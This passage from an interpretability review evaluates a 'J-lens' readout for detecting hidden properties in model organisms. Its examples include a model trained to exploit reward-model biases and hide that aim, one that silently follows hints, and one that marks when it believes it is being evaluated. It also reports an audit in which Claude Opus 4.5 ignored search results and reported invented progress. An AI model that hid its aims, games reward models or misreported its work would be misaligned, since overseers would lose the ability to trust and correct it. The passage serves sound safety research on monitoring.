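A monitor can't run a series of interventions on every sentence, so it has to rely on readouts. To measure how often the readouts are wrong, researchers need cases where they already know what is in the model. One source of such cases is a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a particular hidden property.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" were among the J-lens's top 25 words even at the start of replies to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and neither appeared with the logit lens in the two cases reported for the misaligned model. The difference is clear, but the researchers knew which words to look for. Training a model on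 one hidden aim may also keep that topic active everywhere, while aims that arise in ordinary training might not.

Another test used a Qwen2.5-7B model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. An outside tester used AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well a J-lens readout identified these cases. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that weighed only the words in the transcript. This lead was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance for calling the lens better.

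To check for false positives, the tester removed the hints but kept the labels from the original questions. The lens scored 0.591, which the tester described as chance, but the uncertainty range, 0.532 to 0.659, lies entirely above 0.5. Part of the lens's score may therefore reflect which questions make the model likely to follow a hint, rather than detection of a concealed hint.

### A model that marks when it thinks it is being tested

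Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of several methods in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. The sign then provides a label for each prompt.

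The test compared ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts, and activation oracles. All three were built on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. Each method read an activation from just before the model began to reason and predicted whether the sign would appear. The table shows AUROC for the best version of each method.

| Test set | J-lens | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
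|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The J-lens performs best, but choosing the best of 22 scores on the same data inflates its result. The score Anthropic's team used, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", had a median of only 0.531. The BBH figures also provide little evidence about awareness, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

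The label is also flawed because the sign mostly tracks exam-like formats. It appeared on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5 percent of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model mentioned in 14 percent of HarmBench cases that the request might be an attempt to evaluate it, so a readout that correctly detected this suspicion could count as a false positive. Still, the sign depends on more than format, since it appeared on less than 1 percent of prompts in every set the researchers report when the system prompt denied that there was an evaluation.

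Anthropic's J-lens score looked much better when compared with labels from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The team used NLAs to check about 94,000 positions in transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 for unspoken awareness of being tested. On a sample of these positions, the score separated flagged from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. But this measures agreement between two readouts of the same model, and both could make the same mistake.

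The NLA flagged only 198 positions, or 0.2 percent. A detector that caught 60 percent of these and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the other positions would produce about 119 correct alarms and 9,380 false ones, so about one alarm in 80 would be correct. A detector with a respectable AUROC can therefore still be useless for judging any single sentence.

### Comparing methods on the same cases

The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a common framework for evaluating interpretability claims, because researchers often test their methods in incompatible ways. Even a shared test can favor one method because of which cases it includes or how it defines a right answer.

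Davide and Collovà compared methods on 29 of Minerva's errors. The J-lens showed the right answer in 25 of them and the logit lens in 21, a difference that could be chance. Their probe detected 18 at its best layer but also raised a false alarm on 4 of 20 prompts with true premises. They give no false-positive rate for the lenses, which produce a ranking rather than a yes or no, so the probe's lower count alone doesn't make it the worse detector. The J-lens had no advantage for intervening, either. Removing its direction for the false name restored the right answer in 13 of 25 cases, compared with 12 for the logit lens's direction, as judged by an automatic check.

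Anthropic's team compared the J-lens with NLAs and sparse autoencoders as tools for an AI agent that investigates transcripts. The agent judged 18 claims about what Claude was representing in six transcripts, and another model graded its answers and evidence out of 10. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the NLA on four transcripts. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 with the J-lens, compared with 10.0 and 9.9 with the NLA.

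The correct answers came from an earlier study that used NLAs, which gives NLAs an advantage. In the second of those transcripts, for example, Claude answered an English message in Russian. The NLA's output indicated that Claude had represented the user as Russian from the start. The agent with the J-lens lost points because it found no Russian words at those positions, although nobody has independently confirmed that the NLA's output was correct.

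### From a lead to a tested explanation

An unreliable readout can still be useful if it suggests an explanation that nobody had considered. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability news and received fabricated results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported invented progress. The J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at a position inside the fabricated results, which suggests that Claude had taken the results for a prompt injection. One outside reviewer said this explanation hadn't occurred to them on a first reading.

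The readout doesn't confirm that Claude left the results out because it recognized them as fake, since it could have recognized this and left them out for some other reason. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the concept of fakeness from Claude's activations and checking whether Claude then mentions the results. They would also need a control, such as removing an equally strong but unrelated concept.

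Gurnee and colleagues did part of such a test on a sparse autoencoder feature. The passages that activated it most were about neutron capture, graph algorithms and the Hubble constant, so an obvious label would have been "technical writing". The J-lens instead gave "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for the feature's direction, which suggested that it detects invented content. If so, the feature should also be active in the fictional blackmail scenario, and it was. Suppressing it there reduced the number of responses in which the model called the scenario a test from 28 to 10 out of 50.
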